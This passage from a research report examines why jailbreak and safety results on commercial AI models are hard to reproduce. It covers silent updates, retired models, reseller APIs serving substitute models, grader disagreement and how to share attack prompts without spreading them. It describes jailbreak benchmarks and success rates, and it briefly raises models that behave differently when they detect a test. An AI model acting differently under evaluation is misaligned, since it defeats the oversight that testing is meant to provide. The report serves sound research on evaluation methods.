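Kaplan tested two small open models that he had changed deliberately, not updates from a commercial lab. It is still unknown whether reasoning hides changes as well in much larger models. His questions also looked a lot like test questions, and the method could fail on a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

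### Which change was responsible?

An update unrelated to safety may still weaken refusals. After Kaplan trained Qwen only on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. He hadn't planned this comparison, and the set of requests was small, but the result agrees with earlier research on harmless training data. So when a new model resists jailbreaks less well, the cause could be a faulty patch or unrelated training, such as training on medical advice.

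None of the outside studies of commercial models described above can tie a change in safety to a particular patch. Ford and colleagues say they can't, because an API doesn't show them how a company trained its model or what filters it runs. Chen and colleagues could only guess that a safety layer had been added. Kirgis and colleagues showed that an alias gave very different results on two dates, but not what OpenAI had changed. Kaplan can identify the cause in his experiments because he made each change himself.

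Outsiders have a better chance of identifying the effect of a change when a lab announces it and leaves the rest of the system alone. Mercor's retest of Fable 5 in July came close to these conditions, because Anthropic had replaced a classifier without releasing a new model. But the test measured coding ability, not resistance to jailbreaks.

A lab can run a much cleaner comparison by attacking the same model under the old safeguard and then under the new one, as OpenAI did when it retested its own GPT-5.6 jailbreak after adding mitigations. Outside testers could do the same if labs gave them both versions. CAISI had both versions of Fable 5's safeguards, but the public hasn't seen before-and-after success rates from its tests.

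## Can safety research on a changing model be reproduced?

Researchers can compare two versions of a commercial model only while both are running. Anyone checking the comparison later needs both versions to still be running behind the same filters. Chen and colleagues warned in 2023 that unknown updates could make it impossible to reproduce results from the "same" model. This problem especially affects jailbreak research, because labs change their systems in response to what researchers find.

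### Three meanings of "reproduce"

A team that sets out to reproduce a result could have any of three aims, and a patch affects each one differently.

| Aim | What has to stay the same | Effect of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same run | Prompts, code, settings, grader, model and safeguards | Makes it impossible on a hosted system, unless the lab keeps the old version running |
| Reach the same finding on the same version | Model and safeguards; the second team can write its own prompts and code | Little, if the lab puts the fix in a new snapshot and keeps the old one; a replaced classifier usually makes it impossible |
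| Show that the finding holds for later versions | The question, and the way of scoring answers | None, since the patched system is what the team wants to test |

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproducible if an independent group can get it using the original team's materials, and replicable if the group can get it using its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) found that its attempts to repeat studies of commercial models fit neither definition well, partly because the models had changed.

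Suppose a paper reports that a jailbreak worked on 40 of 100 harmful requests in June. The lab retrains its classifier in July, and in August a second team gets 0 out of 100. The August result is good evidence that the original prompts no longer work, but it doesn't refute the paper's claim about the June system. It would count against that claim only if the second team could show that the system hadn't changed, or if the saved June answers turned out to be harmless. It would be stronger evidence against a broader claim, such as that the technique works on all of the lab's models.

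Responsible disclosure often makes jailbreak research hard to reproduce. A researcher who reports a jailbreak before publishing gives the lab time to patch it, so the attack may no longer work by the time anyone reads the paper. Even with direct access, the UK AI Security Institute could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards because of a configuration problem.

### How often do results reproduce?

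The best figures on reproducibility come from software engineering research, not safety research. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences and found that 69 used OpenAI models. Eighteen of those 69 seemed to include the code and data needed to repeat the work, but only five were complete enough to run. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500. It partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none.

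One of the five papers reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages. In 15 new runs, the success rate was between about 46% and 55%. The original paper didn't specify a GPT-4 version, so the team had to pick one. The gap could come from a different version or something else in the setup, and there is no longer a good way to tell which.

Missing files caused problems for six of the eighteen papers, and retired models for at least four. Many of these failures were unrelated to OpenAI. Researchers can't stop a lab from changing its models, but they can publish complete code.

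### GPT-4o in May and June 2026

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that the same experiment gave opposite results a month apart, even though both runs used the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o.

The experiment, which wasn't about jailbreaks, tested how one model's preferences shape the behavior of another that learns from its judgments. A DeepSeek model answered each task twice, once with a fixed baseline instruction and once with an instruction drawn at random from a list of eleven, such as to solve the problem step by step or to use analogies. GPT-4o chose the better answer. The program then made the random instruction more likely to be drawn again if its answer won, and less likely if it lost.

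Liu then measured whether learning on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, which the researchers described in words. The measure is

γ = ‖*w*_TV − *w*_V‖ / ‖*w*_V‖

Here *w*_V is the list of weights on the eleven instructions after training on visual tasks alone, and *w*_TV is the list after training on text tasks first and visual tasks second. If γ is 0, the text training had no effect on the final weights. Liu counts any γ above 0.5 as a strong effect.

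Over eight runs in May, γ averaged 1.18 and never fell below 0.74. In June it was exactly 0 in all eight runs. Liu concludes that a silent model update is "the only plausible explanation". The difference is far too large to be chance, but it shows only that something changed, and there are several possible causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI changed the snapshot | The result reversed under one snapshot name | The effect was back on June 27 under the same name |
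| The intermediary served another model or returned faulty replies | Both batches went through a proxy called api2d, and the June 27 rerun used a different service | Liu reports having verified the endpoint's identity, but describes no test of the model behind it |
| The DeepSeek model changed | Liu used an alias, `deepseek-chat` | DeepSeek announced no change to it in May or June |
| The experiment's software failed | All eight June values are exactly 0 | The same procedure gave strong effects in May and on June 27 |

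The exact zeros are the most suspicious part, because the program draws instructions at random and two separate training sequences should almost never end with identical weights, even if GPT-4o had no preferences. The simplest way to get exactly 0 is for the weights never to move, for instance because the program got no usable verdicts. In the same paper, Liu excluded another all-zero GPT-4o result as a "data artifact". Zeros also made up 97% of the runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers and 83% of one set of runs with a Qwen model, which an update at OpenAI can't explain.

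The DeepSeek model seems a less likely cause. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company switched `deepseek-chat` to a new model on April 24 and logged no further model change until July 31. DeepSeek therefore announced no switch between the two batches, but it could have made one without announcing it.

Researchers who reach a model through a proxy may be testing a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, often to people in countries the labs don't serve. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model endpoints from three of the services by comparing each endpoint's replies to set questions with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints failed. One sold as GPT-4o mini answered more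 like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The method can be wrong, but it was right 96% of the time on endpoints the researchers had built themselves.

The audit ended in December 2025, so it can't show what api2d was serving the following summer. But it shows that a model's name in a request is weak evidence of which model replied. Under one jailbreak attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through all three resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have made Google's model look considerably safer than it was.

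Liu calls the June 27 rerun an "official API replication", but it went through DMXAPI, which the directory page *DMXAPI* lists as a gateway to several companies' models. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu acknowledges that nobody attempted a replication on the official API.

A silent update is still possible, but a fault in the proxy or the software seems more likely to me, mainly because the effect came back within the month. In June, Liu could have tested this cheaply by sending the same saved pairs of answers to GPT-4o through both OpenAI and the proxy, then comparing the raw verdicts. A test today would show only how the snapshot behaves now. OpenAI says it won't make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has established how well it keeps this promise, and Liu's result doesn't settle the question.

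### A function that passed one day and failed the next

*Test Before You Deploy* describes a smaller case, in which three researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. Sonnet 4.5's results were the same on both days. The researchers thought this suggested an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure.

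Infrastructure can change a model's behavior. The paper cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that degraded Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. Developers using the API would have seen no change in the model's name.

But one function is very weak evidence of another such incident. The researchers worked by hand in Claude's web interface, where they couldn't see exact version identifiers or control randomness. They also saw some prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and they list normal randomness among the possible causes of drift. If Sonnet 4 got this function wrong one time in five, it would pass all three runs on the first day and fail at least one of three on the second about 25% of the time, with no change to the system. The researchers would have needed dozens of runs on each day to make a change at Anthropic a good explanation.

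### When labs retire old models

Once a lab retires a model, outside researchers can no longer check a finding by rerunning the experiment on the same version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that used fifteen models between May 30 and June 11, 2026. The first group of models became unavailable five days after the measurements ended, and by August 17 ten of the fifteen were unavailable. The researchers still had the raw outputs, so others could check the analysis but not rerun the experiment.

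Biomedical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the language-model citations it counted, so one company's retirement schedule can affect a large share of the field's papers.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Specialized versions get three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. The GPT-4o snapshot in Liu's study will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI announced this on October 14, three months ahead, and did not explain why it gave less than its usual minimum notice. GPT-5, which graded the chatbot conversations in the study of delusional users, will shut down on December 11, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to rerun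 the grading with the same model through the standard API.

Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down by contacting OpenAI's sales team. That could help a company that depends on an old model, but it's unlikely to be practical for a graduate student who wants to rerun a paper's experiments. OpenAI's deprecation policy doesn't mention preserving old weights or giving researchers access to them.

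*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that labs let users choose an exact version, keep earlier versions available for a reasonable period, and assure users that they are doing so. These measures would be enough for most research, but jailbreak researchers would also need the old classifiers and system prompts, because the weights alone don't determine whether an attack succeeds. Keeping all of this publicly available would pose a safety risk, since an old system is still vulnerable to every jailbreak the lab has since patched. A lab could instead keep the complete old system offline and let vetted researchers use it on request.

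### What should a paper report?

Good records can't bring back a retired model, but they can narrow down why two results differ.

| What to report | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | The two teams tested different versions of the model |
| Product or API, including the web address that received the requests | An app's extra instructions, or a reseller's substitute model, caused the difference |
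| Date of each run | A known change to the system fell between the runs |
| System prompt | The teams gave the model different standing instructions |
| Reasoning setting | One team let the model reason longer before it answered |
| Sampling settings and output limit | Extra randomness or cut-off replies changed the score |
| Visible classifier actions | A filter or fallback model produced what looked like the model's own refusal |
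| Raw outputs | A grading mistake created the result |
| Grader version and instructions | The teams scored similar answers differently |
| Repeat runs | Ordinary randomness explains the difference |

In research on Claude Fable 5, the test date matters as much as the model's name. Anthropic replaced two of the model's classifiers in summer 2026, so a paper that says only "Fable 5, summer 2026" could refer to any of three systems. A date is less useful when a lab changes a system without announcing it.

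The output limit is easy to overlook. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* tested eleven current models with one prompt, and eight failed under a low limit but gave valid answers under a higher one. Many models now write out their reasoning first and can reach the limit before they answer. In a jailbreak test, a careless grader could count the missing answer as a refusal. The reasoning setting can matter just as much. Kaplan found that a model that looked almost unchanged with reasoning on gave far worse answers with it off.

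Graders can make an even larger difference. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three grading procedures to the same eight attacks on the same three models. The average success rate was 68.3% under one, 26.8% under another and 20.0% under the third. The ranking of the attacks also changed. One attack had the highest success rate under one procedure, at 52.7%, but only 6.7% under another. Someone who has the raw outputs can regrade them all with a single method, even after the models are gone.

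Researchers can report the system prompt they wrote, but *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that API services may add instructions or guardrails that users can't see. Checking a reseller's model once isn't enough, because the reseller can switch models later. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few checks of the model's identity every day or every few thousand requests, and saving each reply's text, length and response time.

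Most papers fall well short of this list. Of the 85 that Angermeir and colleagues examined, 29 gave the temperature, the main setting for randomness, and 50 described their prompts. Eight identified the model only by a general term such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT".

### Open-weight models as controls

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can keep the exact files, and another team can run them years later. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT models' results varied over time. It suggests using frozen open-weight models for work that needs long-term stability, despite the higher computing costs.

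The model stays the same only if the researcher runs their own copy. The name `deepseek-v4-flash` in DeepSeek's API referred to three models between April and September 2026. The company retrained the first version in July, and in September it began sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash. A paper that used DeepSeek's servers could therefore be as hard to repeat as a paper on GPT-4o.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then rewritten with eleven published jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those models may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, harmful or not. Grading errors could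 also play a part. Because the weights are available, researchers can return to the same models to find out which explanation is right, whereas they might have only a few months to do so with a hosted model.

These results apply to models without the filters that surround a commercial system. Maple and colleagues expect systems with guardrails to resist attacks better. A jailbreak that works on an unfiltered open model may not get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers, so the success rate on the open model is a poor guide to the risk from a commercial system.

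Researchers can partly make up for this by running an open classifier in front of an open model, as Peng and colleagues did with Llama Guard 2. They can then patch the classifier and hold everything else fixed, which tests a repair method much more cleanly than any outsider can on a commercial system. Open models are therefore useful for studying how an attack or a patch works. But to measure how well a company's product is protected, researchers have to test that product, and others may be unable to repeat the test.

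### Sharing attacks without spreading them

The most direct way to make a jailbreak study repeatable is to publish every prompt, but this also gives the prompts to attackers. Downloaded copies of a model make the best research controls because labs cannot patch them, but this also means that a published attack on such a model can do the most lasting harm.

Publishing the prompts can also spoil the test. If developers train their models against the published prompts, scores will improve even if the models are no better at resisting new attacks. Despite this risk, JailbreakBench, another benchmark, requires open attack materials so that others can reproduce its results.

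MLCommons, the consortium behind Maple and colleagues' benchmark, is more restrictive. It publishes its methods, scoring rules and measured grading errors. It also publishes an overall result for each model, but it averages the results for each type of harm across all the models. It withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. It reserves the complete records for authorized auditors and researchers, and one member organization has reviewed the attack code.

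Under this arrangement, an ordinary reader can check the reasoning but not the result. MLCommons also decides who gets access, so it chooses who checks its own claims. Maple and colleagues mention third-party verification and timestamped submissions as possible safeguards. For example, a researcher could publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but doesn't reveal its contents. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the prompts they received were the ones used in the study.

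For a single jailbreak on a commercial model, a similar division would probably work. The paper could give the type of technique, the number of attempts, the success rate and the items on the checklist, with the most dangerous parts of the answers removed. The working prompts and full answers would go to the lab and to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, that could run the prompts before the lab patches the model. A dated confirmation from that body would be better evidence than a later attempt to repeat the attack, because by then the lab may have fixed the weakness.
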